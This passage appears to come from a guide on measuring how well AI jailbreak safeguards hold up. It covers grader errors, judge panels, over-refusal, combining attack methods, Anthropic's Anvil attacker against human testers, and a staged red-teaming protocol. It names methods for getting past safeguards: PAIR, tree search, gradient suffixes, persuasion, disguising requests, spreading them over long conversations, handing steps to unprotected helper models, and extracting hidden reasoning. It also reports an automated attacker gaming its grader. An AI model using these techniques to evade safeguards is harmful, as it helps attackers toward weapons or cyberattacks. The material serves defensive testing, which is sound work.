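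The paper also reports that four graders did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. However, people had labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged, so the result applies to contested replies. The graders would look better on a full set of outputs, most of which are plain refusals, but the reported success rate of best-of-N attacks depends on the contested replies. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

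An attack that uses the grader's score in its search can end up exploiting flaws in the grading. Nasr and colleagues saw this when their reinforcement-learning attacker targeted the StruQ defence. The attacker was supposed to make the model print a target phrase, but it could choose the phrase as well as the surrounding prompt. It learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. This raised the score but was not evidence of a weakness in StruQ.

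The fourth lesson in Nasr and colleagues' paper is that automated graders are unreliable. The researchers checked every attack by hand to make sure it had not exploited their scoring. Without that check, their high success rates would be much weaker evidence, because the scores for two of the jailbreak defences included a safety classifier's output.

Graders can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that uses the test's grader as its output filter. The filter blocks everything the grader would call harmful, so the measured attack success rate is zero even if harmful outputs that the grader misses get through. The developer of the weapons filter should therefore not grade its tests with the same classifier, or with one trained on the same data.

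### Panels of judges

A tester who can't read every reply can ask several models to vote. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, did this for three Claude models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack:

- PAIR rewrites a prompt after each refusal.
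- Tree search (TAP) grows many versions of a prompt and drops the weak ones.
- Persuasion (PAP) reframes the request once, without feedback.
- H4RM3L applies fixed disguises, such as ciphers.

One model scored replies during each attack. Five models from different companies then re-judged every reply it flagged as a success, and Franco counted the success only if at least four agreed that the reply was harmful. The paper reports the share of flagged replies that were confirmed, so readers can divide the final success rate by that share to get the rate before re-judging. All figures are percentages.

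| Target | Attack | Rate before re-judging | Share confirmed by the panel | Rate after re-judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | PAIR | 49.4 | 15.5 | 7.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | Tree search | 15.7 | 54.4 | 8.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | Persuasion | 5.4 | 55.2 | 3.0 |
| Fable 5 | PAIR | 15.9 | 29.6 | 4.7 |
| Fable 5 | Tree search | 8.4 | 59.9 | 5.0 |
| Fable 5 | Persuasion | 0.8 | 54.1 | 0.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | Tree search | 9.3 | 93.8 | 8.8 |
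| Fable 5.1 | Persuasion | 10.6 | 71.8 | 7.6 |

The fixed disguises almost never worked, with confirmed success rates of 0.17% on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco ran neither the disguises nor PAIR on Fable 5.1, and tested PAIR on the other two models with only some of the requests.

PAIR seemed three times as effective as tree search against Opus 4.8 before re-judging, but slightly less effective afterwards. PAIR could make up to 12 attempts in each of eight parallel streams and stopped at the first apparent success, so it probably collected false alarms as best-of-N did. A false alarm also ended the search before it could find a real success, so PAIR's confirmed success rate may be too low.

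The result also depends on how many of the five judges must confirm that an attack succeeded. On the two attacks that all three models faced, requiring one vote would give success rates of 10.4% for Opus 4.8 and 9.9% for Fable 5.1. Requiring four votes reverses the order, with rates of 5.8% and 8.2%, and requiring all five gives 1.4% and 4.1%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter than the other judges, confirming 20% of the flagged replies while the others confirmed between 58% and 67%. The unanimous rule therefore mostly reflects Gemini's verdict, while the four-vote rule requires all the other judges to agree when Gemini does not confirm a reply.

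The panel received only replies that the first grader had flagged, so it could not recover anything that grader missed. Its members may also make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests that its graders consistently got wrong while agreeing almost unanimously. Those graders were older and smaller than Franco's, but nobody has checked Franco's confirmed rates against human labels on a large scale.

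Franco read some of the unanimous verdicts for persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the replies opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied what the attacker wanted. One declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives the full content "hedged compliance". A grader that reads only the opening will count such a reply as a failed attack.

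### Scoring the request and the reply separately

The same reply can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale accounts for this. Graders first score the user's request without reading the reply, because a harmless reply would make the request look innocent and a dangerous one would make it look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives an explanation still has to write the code, while one who receives working code only has to direct it at a target.

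The two scores together set the severity of a finding. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, because an attacker can assemble a tool from three partial answers that each look harmless. They also ignore cover stories and score what the user requested.

Scale calls its second score "capability uplift", but that score is less demanding than the fourth threshold. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. If a model wrote a complete port scanner, the user in Scale's scoring would have little to add, but anyone can download a port scanner, so the model would provide almost no uplift under this stricter definition.

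Anthropic uses the stricter sense in its 2026 draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. If a jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools, scoring stops and the finding counts as informational. One of the scale's examples is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbroken model would have scored high for finding it before any other tool could, but would get zero today because every scanner already detects it. A success rate measured at the fourth threshold can therefore go out of date even if neither the model nor the attack changes.

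### Wrongful refusals

As with PIGuard, a low attack success rate means little if the system also blocks ordinary use. Rando and colleagues call a model that refuses every request "safe-but-useless". A tester therefore has to report both the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

Suppose the weapons filter lets through 6% of attacks and blocks 0.5% of harmless chemistry questions. The developer lowers the score at which the filter blocks a message, and the figures become 2% and 8%. Judged only by the attacks it lets through, the filter looks three times as robust, but it also blocks 16 times as many harmless questions. Anthropic makes this tradeoff openly. Its classifiers for Fable 5 block some harmless and low-risk requests out of caution, and the company made this "safety margin" larger than for earlier models.

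Refusals also help explain Franco's results. Fable 5 replied to only 56% of attempts in the tree-search and persuasion tests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Persuasion still worked far less often on Fable 5, at 0.7% compared with 3.1%. The original rates are the right ones for a claim about attackers, since an attacker gains nothing when the model doesn't reply. But Franco sent no harmless requests, so the study can't show whether Fable 5 also fails to reply to those.

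Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. A single number makes models easy to rank, but it can hide which rate changed, so a developer should publish both rates.

The harmless requests also have to be close to the forbidden ones, or almost any filter will pass. Artificial Analysis draws both from the same areas of harm. Scale writes one topic in four ways, checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, and counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Such refusals are an especially serious problem in cybersecurity, where defenders use the same tools and vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models refuse to help legitimate defenders. For realistic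 requests, Scale Labs used 2,390 interactions from a national student cyber defence competition, where participants had permission to do everything they asked about.

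## What each method finds that the others miss

Once a tester has a rule for what counts as success, they can run several kinds of attack on the same forbidden requests and record which attacks succeed on each one. This record is more informative than a separate success rate for each kind of attack. Two methods that each succeed on half the requests may succeed on the same half, in which case the second adds no new successes, or they may together succeed on every request.

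A robustness claim covers every attacker within the threat model, but any one attack method searches only some of the inputs those attackers could send. If different methods search different parts of that space, combining them can find some of the attacks that a single method would miss.

It is fairly clear that each method searches only some of the possible attacks. GCG swaps tokens in a short suffix, so it will never produce a persuasive ten-message conversation. Human testers are unlikely to try a string of fragments from several scripts. A transfer attack can exploit only weaknesses that the target shares with a surrogate model. Testers' access also limits what they find. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers access to unreleased safeguards and to versions of its models with different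 levels of protection. The company credits this access with helping them find more sophisticated weaknesses.

Whether the methods differ enough to matter has to be tested, and the answer can vary between targets. A gradient attack did far better than a reinforcement-learning attacker against the attention gates of Shilov and colleagues. Transferred prompts can succeed where a defence has masked its gradients. In the 2025 competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people broke every scenario, while an automated search broke 69%. When two methods are tried on the same cases, the one with the higher success rate must have broken some that the other missed, but the gap alone doesn't show whether the other also found something extra. In that competition, the automated search can't have broken any scenario that people missed, because people broke them all.

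### Counting a case as broken if any attack breaks it

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a simple combination of four attacks on image classifiers, each run with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD with different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack is a random search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four.

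Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining such different attacks. On some classifiers, one or more of the attacks failed dramatically but at least one always worked well, so a tester who relied on a single attack might have chosen one that failed. Attacks with similar success rates can also fool a classifier on different images, so together they succeed more often than any one of them alone. AutoAttack used about as much computing as earlier tests of the same defences had on average, so its results did not depend on extra computing.

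*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents AutoAE, a successor to AutoAttack in which a program chooses the combination of attacks, using AutoAttack's components as building blocks. The paper calls the diversity of the chosen attacks AutoAE's key property. It tests the resulting ensembles on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that then covered more than 120 defences. For each defence, the leaderboard lists the accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known figure, which can reflect stronger attacks from outside AutoAttack.

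A fixed ensemble like this would work poorly for language models, because nobody can freeze the settings of a human expert and testers have to fit an adaptive attack to each defence. Two teams that test the same chat model with people and adaptive attacks will therefore get less comparable results than two teams that run AutoAttack. The counting rule still applies, though, because the safeguard has failed on a request if even one permitted attacker can get it answered.

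### Union success rate and unique contribution

The union success rate is the share of test cases that at least one of the methods broke. If $B_m$ is the set of cases that method $m$ broke, out of $n$ cases, then for $k$ methods

$$U = \frac{|B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots \cup B_k|}{n}.$$

A method's unique contribution is the share of cases that it alone broke. $U$ would fall by this amount if the tester left that method out.

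Suppose the developer of the weapons filter tries all four kinds of attack on ten forbidden requests.

| Method | Requests broken | Success rate | Broken by no other method | Added to what people broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | None | 1, 3, 4 |
| Transfer | 1, 2, 5 | 30% | None | 1, 5 |
| Adaptive search | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 70% | None | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| People | 2, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 50% | 8, 9 | Not applicable |

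The four success rates average 47.5%, but the union success rate is 90%. The average describes an attacker who picks one method at random for each request and gives up if it fails. An attacker with all four methods would keep trying until one worked.

Adaptive search has the highest success rate but no unique contribution, because the other methods together broke every request it broke. Dropping it for that reason could be a mistake. A developer who had used only human attackers would break four more requests by adding adaptive search, and those two methods alone reach the full 90%. Gradient search and transfer have no unique contribution either, but dropping all three automated methods would cut the union success rate from 90% to 50%. A method's contribution depends on which other methods the tester runs, so unique contributions are a poor guide to dropping more than one method at a time.

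The union success rate describes an attacker with the resources to run every method. If four methods each used 100 hours and together reached 90%, that rate applies to an attacker with 400 hours. Under a threat model that allows 100 hours, the tester has shown only the 70% success rate that adaptive search achieved alone.

More attempts of any kind also raise the share of requests broken at least once. If a method has an independent 50% chance of breaking each request on each run, a second run raises the expected share from 50% to 75%. Before crediting a new method with a 25-point gain, a tester should therefore check how much the old method would have gained from the same additional budget.

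Grading errors add up in the same way. If the grader wrongly records a success on 2% of requests for each method, and the errors are independent, four methods will show a union success rate of about 8% even when none of them has broken the filter. Having a person check the requests that only one method broke is an easy precaution, because false successes are most likely to appear there.

### Anvil and the human testers

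Anthropic has published some of the most direct evidence on how much the findings of human and AI attackers overlap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic judged in October that it had met the goal, and in November it published details of the system, Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on that publication, describes how Anvil works and what it found.

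Anvil is an adaptive attack that runs many independent Claude sessions against the same target in parallel. Researchers can supply some starting strategies, and each session then changes its requests based on the target's replies. Anthropic compared Anvil with its best earlier automated system, which lacked tools for probing a classifier's scores and exploring complicated strategies. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks and the earlier system completed 75. The earlier system therefore completed at most 6 tasks that Anvil missed, so combining the two would have added less than 5 percentage points to Anvil's success rate.

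The table shows how Anvil did against people in three areas, using figures from Anthropic and 智东西.

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: 8 questions on each of 3 classifier generations | More serious jailbreak in none of 24 pairs | More serious jailbreak in 23 of 24 pairs, and 1 tie |
| Cyberattacks: 6 tasks on each of 4 model endpoints | 11 successes reported in the 22 pairs they tried; 2 under Anthropic's strict rule | Success in all 24 pairs |
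| Extracting a model's hidden reasoning: requests sent before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

For the biological test, Anthropic used questions from bounties it ran between April and September 2026, and compared Anvil's findings with the best human submission for each pair. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. In one bounty, according to 智东西, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a highly severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil also produced three universal jailbreaks that were more severe than the best two human candidates, both on average and in the worst case.

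The result is probably too lopsided to be due to chance, even though the 24 pairs reuse eight questions and related classifiers. Access may explain part of it, because Anvil's tools apparently let it probe classifier scores that bounty participants probably couldn't see. Anthropic also built the attacker and the classifiers and made the comparison, so an outside replication would be valuable.

In the cyber test, Anthropic counts a success only if the protected model completes every step itself. The experts reported 11 successes, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that 9 had relied on helper models with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run attack code. Anvil met the standard in every pair, and its first successes took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

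Discarding those nine results is right if the developer claims that nobody can lead the protected model through a whole attack. But a real attacker has no reason to follow that rule and can give the protected model the hard steps and an unprotected model the rest. If the developer claims that its model gives attackers no serious help, it has to measure how much the protected model added in those nine cases to what the unprotected model could have done alone. Anthropic's rule excludes the route the experts used, so the score of 24 to 2 can't show whether Anvil would have found it too.

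In the cyber tests, the safeguards raised the number of messages Anvil needed to complete most tasks from 100 to 1,000 up to 1,000 to 10,000, an increase of as much as 28-fold. That is a lot of extra work for a person typing into a chat window but little for a program that runs overnight. In another cyber exercise, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

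Hidden reasoning is the working that a model does before it answers, which Anthropic's classifiers keep from users. People and Anvil had closer results on it than the request counts suggest, since the worst leaks they found were about equally severe. The comparison of 435 requests with 102,200 also depends only on the first success on each side, so luck may have made the gap larger or smaller. A more reliable figure is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of the 76 target tasks by 102,200 requests.

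Anthropic used the same problem to compare a fixed test set with an adaptive attack. 智东西 reports that, as the company improved its classifiers, the share of stored attacks that they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil could still get through, but needed more requests before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak:

| Target | Requests needed, early classifier | Requests needed, current classifier |
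|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |

With Anvil, the developer could see that an adaptive attacker now had to pay about three times as much. Replaying only the stored attacks would have led the developer to think the problem was nearly solved. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Anthropic does not attribute the whole drop to this work, because it introduced other protections during the same period.

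### Which strategies each side used

Anthropic's biological test compared the most serious jailbreak on each side, which suited its goal of matching the bounty "in aggregate". A system could win that comparison while missing most of what people had found. To compare the range of attacks, Anthropic sampled transcripts from people and from Anvil, had Claude describe the strategies in them, and grouped the descriptions into 54 types. 智东西 gives the results:

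| Who used the strategy | Number of types | How well it scored |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average on 21 of the 30 |
| People only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

Bounty participants used 48 types of attack and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common. Each used some types that the other didn't (18 for the participants and 6 for Anvil), which supports combining the two methods. Anvil was usually more effective with the types it used.

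The count of 18 is uncertain because Anthropic sampled the transcripts, and Anvil may have used some of those strategies in sessions outside the sample. The table also shows only that people tried strategies that Anvil didn't, not that those strategies broke any question that Anvil had failed to break.

### How many strategies did both sides miss?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting how many fish in a second catch carry marks. The same method, capture-recapture, can be used to estimate the number of strategy types. This calculation is an illustration, not one of Anthropic's results.

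People's 48 types are the first catch, Anvil's 36 are the second, and the 30 shared types are the marked fish. People had found 30 of Anvil's 36. If they had found the same share of all the types that exist, the total would be

$$\hat{N} = \frac{48 \times 36}{30} = 57.6.$$

The method therefore gives a total of about 58 types, which would leave about four to find beyond the 54 already known. This estimate is unreliable because the method's assumptions fail badly here.

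The estimate assumes that the two catches are independent. Anthropic's researchers could give Anvil starting strategies, and they had seen what bounty participants submitted. Claude has presumably also learned from what people have written about jailbreaks, and some participants may have used AI models to help them. All of these would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

The method also assumes that every type is equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 100 types, 50 easy and 50 hard. People and Anvil each have a 90% chance of finding any easy type and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 50 types and both find 41 of the same types, so the formula gives $50 \times 50 / 41 \approx 61$. Together they have found 59 types, so the tester concludes that two are missing, when 41 are. These figures are invented, but they are much like Anthropic's real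 ones.

Another problem is that fish are separate animals, while someone has to decide where one strategy ends and the next begins. Those decisions can change the estimate even when the transcripts stay the same. If Claude described the same six strategies differently for people and for Anvil, the six types that seem to be Anvil's alone are the same as six of the human ones. The overlap then rises to 36 and the estimate falls to 48, with nothing left to find. If instead ten of the shared types each combine a human strategy with a different Anvil strategy, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to about 86.

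The number of types isn't fixed either. A new classifier can make a previously useless strategy work, and a new model feature gives attackers new things to try. Most of these failures lower the estimate, so the incomplete overlap is much better evidence that people and Anvil search differently than that they have found nearly all the types.

### Whether strong AI attackers make the mix obsolete

If Anvil beats people in 23 of 24 comparisons, a developer may reasonably ask why it should pay for anything else. The trend toward stronger automated attacks supports this objection. In 2025, people still did better than the automated search that Nasr and colleagues used. Since then, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has reported a fully automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.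 People had fully beaten these filters only once in more than 3,700 hours. Anvil also succeeds more often when a stronger Claude model runs it, so it should improve as new models arrive.

The objection is largely right for a developer who only wants to know whether its filter can be beaten. Anvil matched or exceeded the best human submission in all 24 biological pairs. So at any severity threshold, people broke no pair that Anvil didn't also break, and they add nothing to the union success rate.

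The 18 types that only humans used also matter when a developer decides what to repair. If Anthropic blocked all 36 types that Anvil used, the other 18 would still be open to anyone who thought of them, and half of those scored at least 0.38 when people used them. They might score higher when Anvil uses them, since Anvil did better than people on most of the types they shared. Anthropic could check by giving Anvil the 18 as starting strategies, so that people supply part of what is tried and an AI model carries out the attacks.

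The 18 types are not decisive evidence that red-teaming will always need human attackers. These strategies may be missing from Anvil's attacks because they work poorly, and a later version may use them all. The bounty also had hundreds of participants, so a developer who hired three experts shouldn't expect the same variety.

In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026) argues that if everyone hunts for software flaws with the same frontier models, everyone will have the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which sells the services of human bug hunters, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The concern is still plausible for Anvil, in which Claude attacks Claude. A developer could test it by running Anvil with another company's model and counting the strategy types that appear only with that model.

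Anthropic compares an adaptive AI attacker with people but gives no figures for gradient or transfer attacks on the same questions. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's reasoning to find new requests, so it may be no more likely than a person to find the unreadable strings that GCG produces. The evidence that gradient-based attacks find failures an AI attacker misses comes from other targets, such as the attention gates of Shilov and colleagues.

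Anvil is also a stronger attacker than most outsiders could assemble from the same parts. When Anthropic left the attacking Claude model's safeguards on, they blocked 97% of its red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider would need a comparable model without such safeguards. Until attackers have one, results from people using an ordinary chat window are a better guide to what most attackers can do today, while Anvil's results are closer to a forecast of what they could do later.

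## Running the methods as one programme

A developer who can afford all four kinds of attack still has to decide which to run first, who sees the results and when to stop. One workable order is:

1. Fix the threat model, the success rule, the budgets and the decision that each result would lead to.
2. Replay the fixed test set.
3. Send attacks prepared on surrogate models.
4. Run gradient searches on every component whose weights the testers have.
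5. Run an adaptive search that can see the safeguards' scores.
6. Give human experts the design and the findings so far.
7. Patch the weaknesses.
8. Retest with attacks that nobody used for the patch.

### Reasons for the order

The rules come first because people who have seen the results can usually find a definition of success that suits them. Success rates for the ten puzzle-box replies ranged from 10% to 80%, depending on the threshold. The threat model also determines which failures matter. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers models that might significantly help people with basic science training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected such people to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers detailed and correct, and worried less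 about brief leaks. It set no numerical target because nobody could measure the underlying risk well enough. That is understandable for a company-wide standard, but testers need a number to tell a pass from a fail in a particular test.

Replaying stored attacks takes little effort and can expose a serious problem on the first day. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Developers who replay known attacks before hiring experts can avoid paying them to rediscover public prompts.

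The replay should also include forbidden requests with no attack added, because nobody needs a jailbreak for a request that the safeguards let through. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of a set of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%, according to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Some of the answers GPT-5.6 Sol gave may have been fairly harmless.

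Transferred attacks come next because they take little effort and their results can reveal a faulty gradient search. The testers have to send whatever the gradient search finds through the whole product as ordinary text, because a string that gets past the filter may also prevent the chat model from giving a useful answer.

The adaptive search can start from everything found so far. Testers give it the scores so that it can learn from attempts that the filter blocked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes even broader access: the company's own red-teamers could read the model's private reasoning and its internal safeguard policies. Without this access, many outsiders would need far longer to find the same weaknesses, but a developer wants to find them quickly, before release.

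Experts who work from the findings come late because their time is the scarcest resource, and a developer shouldn't spend it on weaknesses that a script could find overnight. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight chemical weapons questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average.

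### What passes between the stages

The red team should feed human strategies into the automated search. A person who thinks of a new way to disguise a request may tire after trying it on three questions, while a program can try it on every question in thousands of wordings.

Results from automated searches should go to domain experts, such as virologists, who can tell whether the answers would help anyone. Experts can't read everything, so a quicker test has to come first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this kind of screening. Outside testers had to show that an attack worked on several examples before OpenAI ran it on longer hacking benchmarks. In cybersecurity a program can often check whether an exploit works, so the second step needs fewer experts than it would in biology.

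The severity check should also measure how much the jailbreak degrades the model's answers. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. An attacker who got this jailbreak past the safeguards would therefore have kept almost all of the model's capability on these tasks. In Anthropic's challenge, successful jailbreaks usually produced less detailed answers than a model without safeguards. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored 5.1 on average, while the unprotected model scored 8.6. That gap probably exists partly because testers moved on once they reached the passing score of 5.

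Testers should add every confirmed successful attack to the regression set, along with the version of the system it broke, the questions it worked on and the experts' verdict. They should withhold some of these attacks from the people who write the patch until the retest is over. Otherwise the testers will have only new attacks to test the patch with, and those take time to find.

### Testers who start without the findings

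Testers who have read a list of successful attacks tend to look for similar ones, which works well for improving a known jailbreak but poorly for finding a different one. Sharing findings also makes overlap between testers harder to interpret. If three testers independently find the same weakness, outsiders will probably find it too, but if all three read about it in the same memo, their agreement is little evidence of that.

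Some testers should start without the earlier findings and receive them only after recording their own, so that their searches stay independent. They can still have the design documents, since the purpose is not to imitate an ignorant attacker. They will rediscover some known attacks, and the developer has to accept that duplicated work.

OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that got GPT-6 Astra to help develop exploits, while four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The teams had different access and may have used different criteria, so the outside companies' independence may not explain the difference. Still, a developer relying only on the four companies could have concluded that there was nothing to find.

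OpenAI prefers outside testers who have worked on several of its launches, because they already know its policies and systems. That experience saves time, but regular testers may keep using approaches that worked before. Adding one or two newcomers to each round would be an easy precaution.

### Ten days with a biosecurity filter

Suppose the developer of the weapons filter plans to release a new chat model in ten days and wants to test the filter on biology. The developer has the weights of both the filter and the chat model. The budgets and results in this example are invented.

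On the first morning, the developer writes down these rules:

- The attacker has basic science training and ordinary accounts, and can copy any jailbreak that others publish.
- A virologist has written 40 forbidden questions. A question counts as answered if two biologists agree that the reply is correct and detailed.
- A method counts as a universal jailbreak if it answers at least 20 of the 40 questions from an ordinary account, no matter how the testers found it.
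- The filter may block at most 20 of 1,000 harmless biology questions.
- Each stage runs until it has used its budget, even if nothing is working.
- There is time for one patch. If the retest finds a universal jailbreak, the developer delays the release.

The third rule also covers attacks that testers found with special access, because an attacker who obtains the finished prompt can use it without that access. The table shows what testers find at each stage before the patch.

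| Days | Stage | Budget | Questions answered by the best method, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stored attacks | 2,000 prompts | 12 |
| 2 | Transferred attacks | 1,500 prompts built on three open models | 2 |
| 2–3 | Gradient search on the filter | 500 GPU-hours | 5 |
| 3–5 | Adaptive search with scores | 30,000 messages | 17 |
| 2–5 | Three people without the findings | 32 hours each | 9 |
| 5–6 | Three people with the design and findings | 16 hours each | 24 |
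| 6 | Adaptive search started from a human strategy | 10,000 messages | 21 |

The stored attacks show that a recent change has brought back an old weakness in how the filter reads long messages. The developer fixes it that evening and then freezes the system, so that every later stage tests the same version. Otherwise, the later stages might have used much of their budgets on the same weakness.

The gradient search changes the filter's verdict on 26 questions, but the chat model answers only four of them correctly when the testers send the strings as text. One transferred prompt succeeds on a question the search missed. The testers restart the search from that prompt, and the total rises to five.

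The adaptive search finds a way to disguise requests. An automated grader counts 26 successes, but the biologists confirm only 17, so the method falls short of the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The experts who receive the findings then rework the disguise, and the new version gets the model to answer 24 questions.

One of the red-teamers working without the findings spreads each request over a long conversation and gets nine answers. When the adaptive search starts from this strategy, it gets 21. The developer now has two universal jailbreaks, each of which needed both people and a program. Another red-teamer working without the findings has found an unrelated method that gets eight answers. The test lead withholds that result from everyone working on the patch.

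On day 7, the developer retrains the filter on many variations of the two universal jailbreaks. One day is realistic for this. Anthropic reports that it could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. The retest takes days 8 and 9.

| Test | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise, prompts used for the patch | 24 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
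| Long conversation, prompts used for the patch | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| New versions of both, from people who had not seen the training examples | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Sealed method | 8 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| New adaptive search, then reworked by people | 24 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Harmless questions blocked | 11 of 1,000 | 18 of 1,000 |

The patch stops most new versions of the two methods as well as the exact prompts it was trained on. But it does almost nothing against the sealed method, and a new search finds another universal jailbreak. Under the rules set on day 1, the developer has to delay the release.

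The developer chose the limit of 20 before anyone knew which result it would affect, and would lose that advantage by changing it on day 10. Somebody will point out that day that 21 is only two above the highest permitted result and that the biologists hesitated over two of the replies, and they may be right that 20 was arbitrary. The developer could instead make the filter stricter, much as Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers while it worked on their robustness. But that would also create a new filter, which would need its own retest and would probably block too many harmless questions under the current rules.

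The delay also gives the developer time to patch the filter against the sealed method and add that method to the regression set. After that, the method can no longer test whether the filter generalises, so the next retest will need new sealed attacks.

The six people in this example would have been a weak test by themselves. In Anthropic's challenge, 4 of the 339 people who got past the first question answered all eight. If six testers were a random sample of that group, the chance that at least one of them would answer all eight is

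$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{4}{339}\right)^6 \approx 7\%.$$

Professional testers should do better than that, but a small team that finds nothing is still poor evidence that a filter is strong.

### What developers report

The table compares the protocol with Anthropic's 2025 report and two system cards that OpenAI published in 2026. OpenAI measures compute as the equivalent number of hours on an Nvidia A100 chip.

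| Stage | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed attacks | Known jailbreaks and bug bounty prompts | Known prompt injections | Old jailbreaks and a fixed set of new ones |
| Attacks from surrogates | Not reported | Not reported | Only prompts written against earlier GPT models |
| Gradient search | Not reported | "Optimization-based search", with no details | Not reported |
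| Adaptive search | Not reported | Yes, as part of over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated testing | Yes, with 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the work |
| People | Public challenge, internal and outside testers, bug bounty | Four companies and UK AISI | Four companies |
| Patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retest with new attacks | Yes, on later attacks from an earlier exercise | Yes, in repeated rounds with UK AISI | Under way, with no results for the patches |

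Both companies publish shortened versions of internal reports, so they may have run tests that the table lists as not reported. Still, it is notable that neither gives a clear account of gradient attacks, since both hold the weights of their own classifiers and could run them. They may consider such attacks irrelevant because outsiders only have access to a chat window. But in Gao's experiment, a short gradient search fooled a classifier that had resisted simple rewording, which suggests that gradient attacks can find weaknesses that people would miss.

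Anthropic's main results from human red-teaming come from classifiers that it never released. The production classifiers were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. To compare the two systems, it replayed prompts that had succeeded against an early version in bug bounty testing. An older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of these prompts, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. The release candidate was better at blocking these old attacks, but people attacking it directly might have found different ones. Anthropic also ran some red-teaming and a bug bounty on newer versions, and found several jailbreaks that it could fix.

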